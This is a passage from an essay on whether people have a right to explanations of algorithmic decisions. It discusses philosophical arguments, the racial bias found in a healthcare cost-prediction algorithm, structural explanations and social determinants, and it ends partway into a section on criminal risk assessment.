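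Vredenburgh next argues that this interest matters most in institutions that are hierarchical and that people can't avoid. In a hierarchy, some people set rules for others and back them with sanctions. Knowledge is also scattered, so people may not know the rules they are under, and rule-makers may not know whom their rules hurt. Hierarchy alone doesn't justify a right to explanation, because hierarchies also produce much good and explanations cost money. The case becomes strong when people have no real choice about taking part, either because the institution, which may be a private firm, has unavoidable power over them or because it distributes goods that justice requires them to have access to. Such an institution can legitimately punish people only if they had the chance to obey the rule, and competition for its benefits is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out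 what counts.

If opacity threatens this interest, an explanation must provide the missing information. Vredenburgh argues for two kinds. A *rule-based normative explanation* states the rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it in this case. People need this to object to a rule or a decision. A *rule-based causal explanation* states the rule and what generally helps people satisfy it, which they need to plan. For a loan, it would describe what makes borrowers more likely to repay, whereas a counterfactual describes what would have changed the model's output.

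Vredenburgh argues that most people need an explanation, as well as evidence of wrongdoing, to challenge a decision. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that result alone, but Vredenburgh notes that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected them because of their credit score probably won't know that the employer takes the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful. Without knowing the reason for the rule, they can't see what is wrong with it.

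The last premise is that the burden is tolerable, but Vredenburgh faces a dilemma here. An explanation simple enough for everyone may be too inaccurate to use, while one tailored to each person would require the institution to gather extensive data and document every detail of its decisions. Tailoring may also invade people's privacy. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that a decision-maker can give useful advice only if it knows about parts of a person's life that the model ignores, and that it may be harmful for the decision-maker to know these things.

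Vredenburgh's solution is to require only a high-level description of the rules, together with free access to experts, such as the caseworkers who help people claim welfare. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how useful a general description can be. It estimated people's fortnightly earnings by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 from January to June, then earned nothing and claimed benefits from July to December. The system would credit them with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and demand some of the benefits back. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest mistaken debts without any details of how the system had handled their own case.

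But that system used simple arithmetic, which anyone can describe accurately. For a neural network, the high-level rule is an approximation, and Vredenburgh accepts that some approximations will be poor. She argues that the right doesn't apply when little is at stake. In her view, when much is at stake and the institution imposes harms or controls entitlements, it must not use a procedure so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided that the explanation leaves the competitors on an equal footing.

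### Exit, authority and action

Vredenburgh doesn't offer a checklist, but her argument implies three questions to ask about any decision with enough at stake:

- Exit: can the person realistically avoid or leave the institution?
- Authority: does the institution make and enforce rules for them, or control a good they need?
- Action: could they, or someone acting for them, do anything with an explanation?

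A criminal court is the clearest case because the defendant can't choose another court, the judge can send them to prison, and the defendant can use the judge's reasons to appeal the ruling.

Suppose a warehouse is the only large employer in a small town and uses a model to decide whom to dismiss. Its workers can quit, but many would have to move house. The firm controls their hours and income. A dismissed worker who learned that the model had counted an approved absence as a missed shift could ask the firm to correct the error. The case for an explanation is strong, but less certain than in court, because Vredenburgh leaves open how many labour-market decisions the right covers. The case would be weaker in a city with fifty similar employers, unless all fifty used the same model. Vredenburgh similarly writes that if the government required banks to use several credit-scoring models, a personalised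 explanation of any one set of criteria would matter less.

A listener who dislikes a music service's recommendations can switch to another service in minutes, and the first service can't make them do anything. They might be able to use an explanation, perhaps by changing which songs they skip, but this test gives them no claim to one. A musician whose income depends on the same service may have a claim if most of the audience is there and the service alone decides which recordings to promote.

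Exit partly overlaps with stakes, since a loss is worse when nothing can replace what is lost. Authority adds a consideration that stakes don't cover. A friend's refusal to lend someone $5,000 may harm them as much as a bank's would, but the friend doesn't run an institution that people depend on for credit.

It is better to ask what people could do with an explanation if the institution had fair procedures for hearing them, even if it has none now. Alfano (2023), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, defines recourse as a systematic capacity to reverse unfavourable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies. If people needed that capacity before they could claim an explanation, an institution could escape its duty to explain by abolishing appeals. Vredenburgh treats explanations and appeals as parts of one package because neither is much use without the other.

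People can also act on an explanation in ways that leave them worse off. In March 2025 the US State Department announced it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas and other designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students whose posts showed it. News reports counted 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, imagines the government telling a student that she would have kept her visa if she had left certain phrases out of her posts. Other students could easily act on that explanation by avoiding the same phrases. It would then extend the government's control over what they say without showing whether the policy was justified. This supports Vredenburgh's view that people need the reasons for a rule as well as advice on how to satisfy it.

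### Democracy, agency and trust

Vredenburgh's right belongs to the individual, whereas Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues for a duty of explanation owed to the political community. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. Governments do this, and so do social media companies when they police speech or decide what people see. Governing power is permissible only if those who hold it follow legitimate procedures and have proper authority. Lazar adds a publicity requirement that reasonably competent members of the governed community must be able to find out whether these conditions are met, which they can't do unless the people in power explain their decisions.

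The democratic argument covers uses that the exit test misses. When a platform demotes a user's post, the user loses little and can go elsewhere, but the platform's ranking policy, applied to everyone, can change the course of public debate. The public therefore has a claim to an explanation of the policy, even if no single user has a claim to an explanation of why a post was demoted. The argument applies less to decisions that don't involve governing, though Lazar accepts that explanations can matter there for other reasons. It may also serve the foreign students poorly, because they are subject to the visa policy but aren't full members of the community the government answers to.

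A different argument starts from deliberative agency, the ability to form judgements and plans based on one's own reasons. A patient deciding whether to have an operation has to know why the doctor recommends it, what it might achieve and what could go wrong. People have a claim to knowledge they lack only if it bears on plans central to their lives and some other person or institution is responsible for providing it. A driver who doesn't know about a blocked roundabout may be late for a meeting, but the loss is too trivial to create a right to the information.

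On this argument, a patient has a claim to reasons even if they could choose among twenty hospitals and no doctor has authority over them. As with Robbins's loan refusals, the claim holds whether software or a person made the diagnosis. The explanation must give reasons the patient can weigh, such as why the clinician relied on the software in this case, because a technical account of how it processed a scan would not help them decide. The claim is the patient's own, so publishing the hospital's policy would not satisfy it. The drawback is that the argument also applies to partners and friends, who may owe people reasons too. Other considerations, such as authority, are therefore needed to show which explanations a law should require.

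In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, the business ethicists Kim and Routledge (2022) begin with informed consent. When someone signs up for an online service, they let a company process their data because it has explained what it will do. But a company that uses machine learning can't say in advance everything its models will infer, so both the explanation and the consent are incomplete. Kim and Routledge argue that the consent must therefore rest partly on trust. By asking for consent, the company invites people to trust it with what neither side can foresee, and this commits it to answering for what happens later.

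Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this commitment. People whom a company's algorithm has harmed or wronged have a right to a *remedial explanation*. In 2019 Jamie Hansson and her husband applied for an Apple Card. They filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher, but his credit limit was twenty times hers, and customer service blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge think an applicant like Hansson should learn how the system works in general and which features affected her result. A right to an *updating explanation* doesn't depend on harm. Their example is a student who has used a job search engine for a year, reads that algorithms can discriminate, and wonders what the site has been doing with her data. She can leave at any time, but she needs an explanation to decide whether to do so.

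The updating right covers targeted advertising and other services that people are free to leave, which Vredenburgh's argument mostly excludes. But the trust argument is weak where hers is strongest. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or someone can justifiably proceed without it. A defendant never agreed to be assessed by the court, so the court hasn't invited any trust that it could betray.

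Who receives the explanation also matters in practice. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) warns that individual rights leave users with the burden of challenging bad decisions. Few people have ever used their existing right to ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, and the paper predicts that even fewer will use a right to explanation. A system's bias may also become visible only when many people's explanations are compared. Vredenburgh's free experts could help with both problems. An adviser who had seen fifty applicants like Kyle Behm could notice a pattern that none of them could see alone, so an individual right would also benefit the public.

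### Whether anyone can supply the explanation

Taylor doubts that automated systems can supply what these arguments demand, for two reasons. First, explaining a decision requires identifying something that made a difference to it, which may be impossible in a complex model. Second, identifying that factor may not be enough. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long history of loans. That history might count because it shows responsible borrowing, or only because it is associated with wealth. These reasons differ greatly in fairness, and an applicant who asks which one applies wants the criterion justified. Taylor argues that a model has no reasons to give, and compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained.

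Taylor adds that a serious right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of actuaries or bank managers, as well as an overhaul of banking, medicine, policing and other sectors. Taylor recommends instead judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, whatever happens inside the model.

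Vredenburgh's account avoids the problem about reasons because the institution must give the normative explanation she requires. A model has no reason for using loan history, but the bank that chose to use the model should have one. Taylor answers that companies often keep their reasons secret too. They do, but a law can end a company's secrecy, whereas it can't make a neural network simple. Taylor also allows that if a secretive company became more open, people could reasonably ask for its reasons. The argument is therefore much stronger against demanding reasons from models than against demanding them from institutions.

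Judging by outcomes also serves the public better than the individual. An audit might show that a city's teacher scores are unreliable, but a dismissed teacher needs to know what to dispute at the hearing. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that explanations must be reliable, meaning that they track the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check them, to be useful for self-advocacy. Even when the institution does the explaining, they find, these requirements conflict with accuracy in settings where decision-makers can't set criteria in advance and have to discover them as they go. A committee funding unusual research, for instance, may recognise a good proposal that it couldn't have described beforehand. If it had to give reasons that outsiders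 could check, it might fall back on counting publications and choose worse projects. Cordasco and Véliz find that a similar conflict arises for AI systems, and conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also reject a general right, which they consider often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

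Vredenburgh has two possible replies. First, she doesn't demand a full account of each decision. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) notes that she allows somewhat inaccurate explanations if they suit the stakes. Second, some institutions should not discover their criteria as they go. If a court punished people under a standard it had worked out during the trial, it might judge character very accurately, but nobody could have obeyed the standard beforehand. The objection is therefore weak for punishment and welfare entitlements, and stronger for research grants and senior appointments. Teaching lies somewhere in between, because a school may learn only gradually what good teaching is, but a teacher facing dismissal still needs a standard to meet.

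Cordasco and Véliz accept that people sometimes have a claim to a detailed explanation, but they hold that this claim rests on legality, fairness or trust. A court, for example, might have to show that it applied the law, and a card issuer that it treated a husband and wife alike. On this view, institutions would still owe many of the same explanations, but a person would have to show more than that an explanation would help them advance their interests.

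### Justifying the target

An institution that gives reasons for its rule has to go beyond the model. Vredenburgh's example of credit scores in hiring shows why. If a bank and an employer use the same model to predict whether people will repay their debts, every attribution, counterfactual and global summary of the model is identical in the two settings. But the bank can defend its choice of target because it cares about repayment, while the employer would have to show that repaying debts is a good proxy for being trustworthy at work. Since the justifications differ and the model doesn't, no account of the model alone could contain either justification.

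The kind of causal explanation Vredenburgh requires also goes beyond the model, because it describes what makes people repay. She says producing one means doing social science.

But neither has to be a structural explanation. A bank that says "we predict repayment because we lose money when people default" has justified its target without mentioning any social condition. Vredenburgh asks only for the main reasons for a rule, so this sentence might satisfy her. The other arguments also call for explanations that go beyond the model but need not cover social structure. A clinician may have to say why they trusted the software, and a website operator may have to say where it obtained someone's data.

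A short answer would not be enough for IMPACT. A large part of each teacher's score was an estimate of how much they had contributed to students' results in annual standardised tests. Nearly a quarter of students in the city's richest ward came from low-income families, compared with 88% in the poorest. Hunger or homelessness can hold back a child's results however good the teacher is. To justify its target, the city would have to show that the scores measured teaching equally well in both wards, which it could not do without explaining how poverty affects test results. A dismissed teacher could learn from an attribution that low test results had pulled down their score, but not whether those results reflected their teaching.

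Pamuk would require this kind of justification from governments in general. Officials would have to explain to the public why a system optimises a particular quantity, how and how well its developers trained it to do so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. Pamuk's main evidence is the formula that the British government used to predict A-level grades, which English students need for university, after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. The formula wasn't machine learning, but it raised the same questions. It combined each school's past grades with each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

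As in Garfinkel's classroom, one student could move up only if another moved down, and telling a student to aim for a higher rank would have hidden this. The public learned more when government officials said they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep grades close to past averages, because people could then see how those aims had penalised particular kinds of school. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned.

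Pamuk uses the case to argue against Lazar. A minister had authorised the formula, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground, so on Pamuk's reading it met Lazar's procedural standards. Lazar may be able to reply that the values behind those standards include a society in which people relate as equals, and that a formula favouring private schools arguably violated that value. Either way, the case shows that the public may need to hear about a system's social effects even when its procedures are in order. It doesn't show that explanations are enough to correct a system, and Pamuk notes that they work only where the public is engaged and can sanction officials effectively.

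Some exercises of power call for less explanation. A driver fined by a speed camera can't opt out of traffic law, and the state owes them an explanation they can use to contest the fine. But the camera measures speed, which is what the law limits. The state can justify penalizing speed by pointing to the danger of driving fast, and it can show that the reading was correct without explaining the driver's social circumstances. The city has no direct measure of good teaching, and the proxy it chose also reflects how poor a teacher's students are.

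## Social causes as a test: healthcare costs mistaken for need

The contrast between a speed camera and Washington's teacher scores suggests a test of how far an explanation must reach. An explanation must go beyond the model when three things are true:

- the model-level answer is correct
- it leaves the question that someone asked unanswered
- the missing cause lies in how the data, the target or the use of the model came about

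A wrong model-level answer may need only a better method, and one that is hard to follow may need only clearer wording. Even when the answer leaves out a cause, that cause may not be social. If a clinic's blood-pressure monitors read 10% low, a model that relies on the readings will underestimate the patients' risk, and nobody could learn why by studying the model. The faulty monitors explain the error, but this explanation is not structural, because a structural explanation must cite a social condition.

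The test does not determine whether anyone owes the explanation, which still depends on matters such as stakes and power. Its best-known application is to an American healthcare algorithm, the main case study in Smart and Kasirzadeh.

### The algorithm and its patients

In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of software that health systems used to choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme, which provided dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places were expensive, so health systems wanted to give them to the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assessed about 200 million Americans a year.

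Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but this team had the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the quantity it predicted. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

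At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses probably don't fully explain the gap.

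Yet the algorithm predicted cost, as its developers had trained it to do, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But the relationship between cost and illness differed between the groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Less of the money spent on their care went to specialists and inpatient surgery, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

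Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in two ways how much this mattered. First, they kept the algorithm but corrected its ranking by repeatedly replacing a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be in the year the algorithm was predicting, so the procedure can serve as a benchmark but could not be used to select patients in practice.

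Second, they trained new models in the same way on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This gain is smaller than in the first calculation, but a hospital could actually run such a model. The trade-off was that the top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending under the chronic-conditions model, compared with 16.5% under the total-cost model.

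Doctors made many of the final decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from each band of scores, in the same numbers as the doctors did, would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two shares could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9%.

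### What has happened since

These figures come from one hospital a decade ago, and the algorithm has probably changed since. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a later version.

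It is harder to tell how far other organisations followed. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) quotes an insurer that used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business" and a clinical organisation that still wanted basic information about which algorithms were in use.

American regulators first asked for more openness but have recently moved to ask for less. A federal rule proposed in April 2023 and later finalised required developers of certified health software to disclose information about their predictive tools. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the aim was to let clinicians assess the tools for fairness as well as validity. A 2024 rule prohibited discrimination through tools that support patient care decisions. Healthcare providers had until May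 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify where they used such tools, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that the government's enforcement plans had become unclear.

In June 2026, the US health department (HHS, 2026) announced that a court had struck down the second rule's provisions on gender identity but that its core protections remained. The disclosure requirements may not last. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a proposal to revise them, and Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency would remove them because they had shown no clinical benefit and conflicted with the White House's deregulatory policy.

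### The mechanism in symbols

A small model shows why studying the algorithm could not have revealed the problem. Let *N* be a patient's need for care and *C* the cost of the care they receive. In group *g*,

C = a × N

where *a* is the group's spending per unit of need. Suppose *a* is 1.0 in group A and 0.8 in group B, and that the algorithm predicts cost perfectly, so that each patient's score equals *C*. A patient's need is then the score divided by *a*. For two patients who both score 8,

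need in group A = 8 / 1.0 = 8

need in group B = 8 / 0.8 = 10

At every score, patients in group B need 25% more care than patients in group A. If the hospital enrols everyone who scores at least 8, a patient in group A with a need of 8 gets a place, but a patient in group B with a need of 9 doesn't, because they score only 7.2.

The value of 0.8 is realistic. If the number of chronic conditions measures need, the hospital's figures at the 97th percentile imply that *a* was about 3.8 / 4.8, or 0.79, for Black patients relative to white patients. The formula assumes that spending rises in proportion to need, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

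Now suppose that both patients also cost 8 last year, that the average score is 5, and that the algorithm simply carries last year's cost forward. The attribution is the same for both:

8 = 5 (average score) + 3 (past cost)

This is correct for each patient, but it doesn't show that one of them is sicker. A more faithful method could not add anything, because the algorithm treats the two patients identically. A counterfactual doesn't reveal the difference either, since either patient would have scored 9 if their past cost had been 9. The value of *a* appears nowhere in the algorithm. Discovering it requires measuring need separately, and explaining it requires finding out why equal need leads to unequal spending.

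Greater accuracy wouldn't help, because the algorithm in this example already predicts cost without error. More information can even make the ranking worse. Suppose the algorithm uses only diagnoses, which measure need exactly, and each group makes up half the patients at every level of need. Patients with a need of 10 cost 10 in group A and 8 in group B, so the best single prediction is 9 for all of them, and the algorithm ranks everyone by need. If developers add past cost as an input, the algorithm predicts 10 and 8 instead. These predictions are exact, but they rank patients in group B below patients in group A who have the same need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the care management case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients are selected when the target is biased.

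### Why equal need led to unequal spending

Lack of insurance can't explain the $1,801 gap, because every patient was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues drew two broad possible explanations from earlier research. One is poverty, which can keep insured people from getting care if they live far from a clinic, lack transport, or can't leave work or children. The other is race itself, through discrimination, doctors' beliefs about Black patients' pain, or distrust of medicine. Some studies trace that distrust partly to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

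Smart and Kasirzadeh say that Black patients cost less because of historical exclusion, poor access and underinvestment in Black communities. They may well be right, but the hospital study didn't measure how much each cause contributed. It gives strong evidence that the choice of target produced the racial gap, but weaker evidence for any particular explanation of why spending differed.

The two papers also judge the developers differently. Smart and Kasirzadeh think the choice of cost reflects a fundamental misunderstanding of how cost relates to need. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, since the programme existed partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged algorithms by how well they predicted costs when it evaluated ten widely used ones.

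How far the explanation must go depends on who is asking, as in Garfinkel's classroom. A patient who wants to know why they scored 8 rather than 9 can find out from an attribution. A hospital that wants to know why its Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score needs to know that the model predicts cost and that less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Those two facts are enough for the hospital to ask for a different target. A public health agency that wants to close the spending gap itself needs to know about transport, discrimination and trust.

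### Why the rules are what they are

A year before the hospital study, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separated two complaints about machine learning. A model is inscrutable if people can't follow its rules, and nonintuitive if they can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. A clear description of the rules solves the first problem but not the second, because people can still ask why these are the rules. Selbst and Barocas argue that nobody can answer that question from the model alone, since the answer lies in how people developed it.

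In practice, people often fill the gap with intuition. Selbst and Barocas discuss a model, studied by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted complications from pneumonia and associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone with a little medical knowledge would distrust that rule, but the records behind it were accurate. Patients with asthma did survive more often, because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got faster, more focused treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home might have sent away patients with asthma who needed that treatment to survive.

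The pneumonia case meets the test for an explanation that goes beyond the model, because "asthma lowers the predicted risk" is true but doesn't explain why asthma patients did better. The missing cause is a hospital routine, so the explanation is structural in Young's broad sense, even though the routine wronged nobody.

Intuition helped here because asthma has an obvious connection with breathing. Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known how to interpret it. The care management algorithm presents the opposite difficulty. Sick people generally do cost more, so an expert who saw "past cost" at the top of an attribution would probably have been reassured.

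Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document their decisions. The records should cover the goals and constraints behind the project, how these shaped the target, data and inputs, and how people use the output. They should also say which options the developers rejected and why. A company could publish the records as an impact statement or keep them private until a regulator or court asked for them.

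The records could sometimes help defend a model that looks suspicious. In one hypothetical case, rejected applicants sue a lender whose model uses social media data with no intuitive link to repayment. If the law allowed only intuitive inputs, the lender would lose. With good records, its engineers might show that they had tested the model without the data and found a larger racial disparity.

The healthcare case shows a limit of documentation. Records of that algorithm could have included good reasons for predicting cost, since insurers measure it well and the whole industry used it. Those reasons go beyond the model, but they would not have exposed the bias unless someone had also checked whether equally ill people had the same healthcare costs.

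### Other routes into a model

The table lists four ways social conditions can affect a model's output, including a badly chosen target, and gives a sign of each that an investigator could look for.

| Route | What happens | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model predicts a proxy that relates differently to the real quantity in different groups | People with equal scores differ on a more direct measure of the real quantity |
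| Who is in the data | Past choices or poor access kept some people out of the records | A group's share of the data is far below its share of the people the model will assess |
| What an input means | The same value reflects different circumstances for different people | A value that lowers scores is much more common in one group |
| Feedback from use | Earlier decisions affect the data that developers later use to train or check the model | Outcomes exist only for people whom the model selected, or depend on the treatment they received |

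The invented company in Smart and Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with its mostly male hiring records and the third with its penalty for career gaps. It could easily suffer from feedback too. If it never hires people with career gaps, it will never collect evidence that they do the job well, so retraining will not remove the penalty.

The formula used to calculate a model's input can also include a social convention. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) describes how British medicine used correction factors for ethnicity when estimating kidney function from blood tests. These corrections could change the estimates for Black patients, and therefore decisions about specialist care or transplants. Collecting more data wouldn't fix this kind of problem, because the distortion is in the calculation itself.

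These signs are reasons to investigate, but each can have an innocent explanation. For example, men are rare in breast cancer records mainly because few men get the disease.

### Groups and individuals

One objection to structural explanation is that it explains a disparity between groups but not the individual output. The algorithm gave a particular patient a score of 8 because of that patient's insurance claims, and its inputs did not include the history of American medicine.

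The objection is partly right. In the worked example, *a* was 0.8 for everyone in group B, but in reality it would vary. Suppose it is 0.6 for half the group and 1.0 for the other half. A patient in group B who scores 8 may then have a need of 13.3 or of 8, and in the second case the score is not too low. The group's average doesn't show which need the patient has. A Black patient who learns of the hospital study has good reason to ask a doctor to check their need directly, perhaps with laboratory tests, but can't conclude that their own score is wrong.

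Still, some questions about individuals do have structural answers. If a patient cost little last year because the nearest clinic was two hours away by bus, the journey helps explain why their score understates their illness. Haslanger's explanation of why Lisa left her job similarly depends on the wages and childcare available to her. The objection only rules out assuming that a condition affected someone merely because it is common in their group.

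### Whether anyone can measure structure

The word "structure" may also seem too vague to support a testable explanation, since even specialists use it in different senses. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) applies "structural" to any setting where relationships among entities shape outcomes, including road networks and rankings. If almost anything counts as structure, no test could show that a structural explanation is wrong.

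Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, offer a more precise vocabulary. Kasirzadeh is one of the paper's authors. They define a social determinant as a variable that meets three conditions:

- it describes a context, such as a neighbourhood or an institution, so everyone in that context has the same value
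- social forces, such as policy or investment, account for much of its variation between contexts
- if it is an average or total over people, the boundaries of the group don't depend on the characteristics of the people it describes

School funding per pupil in a postcode area qualifies. A person's race doesn't, because it describes an individual. The postcode itself doesn't qualify either, because it is only a label, though it can stand in for real conditions. Tang and colleagues remark that people can improve the schools or the air within a postcode but not the postcode itself. The third condition excludes the racial composition of districts whose boundaries officials originally drew by race.

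With variables like these, researchers can find differences that comparisons by race and sex alone would miss. Tang and colleagues used 2023 census data from California to compare African American women in areas with different levels of deprivation, as measured by an existing index. The women's median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived.

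They also examined about 54,000 breast-screening records from a healthcare system that applied one guideline everywhere. Among white women, the average age at first screening differed by more than three years between richer and poorer areas, and the median by nearly five. Worse transport or access to care might explain this, but different guidelines can't. In a simulation, giving women in poorer areas the screening ages of women in richer areas raised early detections by about 7%, from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. Tang and colleagues caution that the simulation doesn't establish what caused the difference.

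They argue that ignoring context can also lead to poor remedies. In their mathematical model of college admissions, a college reserves places for an underrepresented minority. Other applicants from poor areas, who went to the same poorly resourced schools, must then compete with better-prepared applicants from rich areas for fewer places. Surprisingly, the quota is more likely to cause this harm as the gap between rich and poor areas narrows.

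The definition is still somewhat vague, because someone has to judge whether social forces explain enough of a variable's variation. A link between an area's deprivation and its residents' health also doesn't prove that one causes the other. But the definition makes structural claims possible to disprove. If long journeys to clinics explain why Black patients cost less, then white patients who live equally far away should also cost less than their illnesses would predict, and the racial gap should shrink when researchers compare patients at the same distance. If neither happens, distance is the wrong explanation. The trial that randomly assigned patients to doctors provided an even stronger test of a different explanation, the relationship between patient and doctor.

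### Audits without social theory

Perhaps none of this theory is necessary, since Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with health records, and the manufacturer reduced it by 84% without establishing why Black patients cost less. Auditors can now automate part of this work. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a tool that compares possible targets and helps developers choose the least biased one. In a test on healthcare claims, the tool needed data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to choose among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

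This is a strong objection to requiring a full social history before anyone fixes a model. A hospital that discovers such a gap should change the model's target at once and study the causes of the spending gap later.

But auditors have to decide what to compare the scores with. The care management algorithm would have passed if they had compared its scores with actual costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a reliable measure, and that the flaw appears only when someone asks whether cost adequately represents need among people with unequal access to care. AEquity, similarly, can only select from the targets people give it.

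Auditing the explanations instead of the scores doesn't avoid the difficulty. Ferrara describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second model used to predict people's group from the attributions for their decisions. If it does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. But in the worked example, two patients with the same past cost have identical attributions. If past costs had the same distribution in both groups, the inspector would do no better than chance, even though group B would be sicker. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue more generally that auditors can't use explanations produced after the fact to certify that a model's reasoning is fair unless they also make assumptions about causes.

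Knowledge of social conditions also matters when developers choose a new target. The number of recorded chronic conditions is a closer measure of need than cost is, but a person who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Suppose records capture all the need in group A and 90% of the need in group B. A model that predicts recorded illness would then give a score of 9 both to a patient in group A with a need of 9 and to a patient in group B with a need of 10. The gap in need at equal scores would fall from 25% to 11%, but an auditor who used the same records to measure need would find no gap. Laboratory results offer a partial check, but they too exist only for patients who have been tested.

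## Criminal justice: when arrests stand in for crime

Auditors of the care management algorithm could check its scores against blood tests, but no comparable check exists for crime. Police and courts mainly have records of offences that someone reported or an officer noticed, and the tools that predict crime are trained on those records.

Risk assessments estimate the chance that a particular person will reoffend, and judges and parole boards consult them when deciding bail, sentencing and parole. By 2022, at least 60 American jurisdictions used them in bail decisions. Predictive policing software usually forecasts where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a survey in which more than 30 of the 50 largest American police forces had adopted such software or were exploring it.

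Stakes and power both support a defendant's claim to an explanation. A resident of a heavily patrolled street also has a claim. They lose less from any one patrol, but they can't opt out of policing, and the losses add up over the years. It is harder to say whether these explanations must go beyond the model.

### What the scores predict

The best-known risk assessment is COMPAS, developed by Northpointe (now Equivant). It turns 137 items from an interview with the defendant and from criminal records into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the main score as a prediction of "a new misdemeanor or felony offense" within two years. But when the company tested the score in 2009, it counted people as reoffenders only if they were arrested and charged.

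These are different quantities. Leaving aside arrests of innocent people,

P(re-arrest) = P(reoffending) × P(arrest, if the person reoffends)

Suppose two people each have a 40% chance of reoffending, but police catch half of reoffenders in one person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the other's. A model that correctly estimates the chance of re-arrest will put their risks at 20% and 10%. It has the same fault as the healthcare algorithm, because it predicts arrest rather than offending, just as that algorithm predicted cost rather than need. Predicting reconviction instead would filter out some mistaken arrests, but police would still have to detect the offence first.

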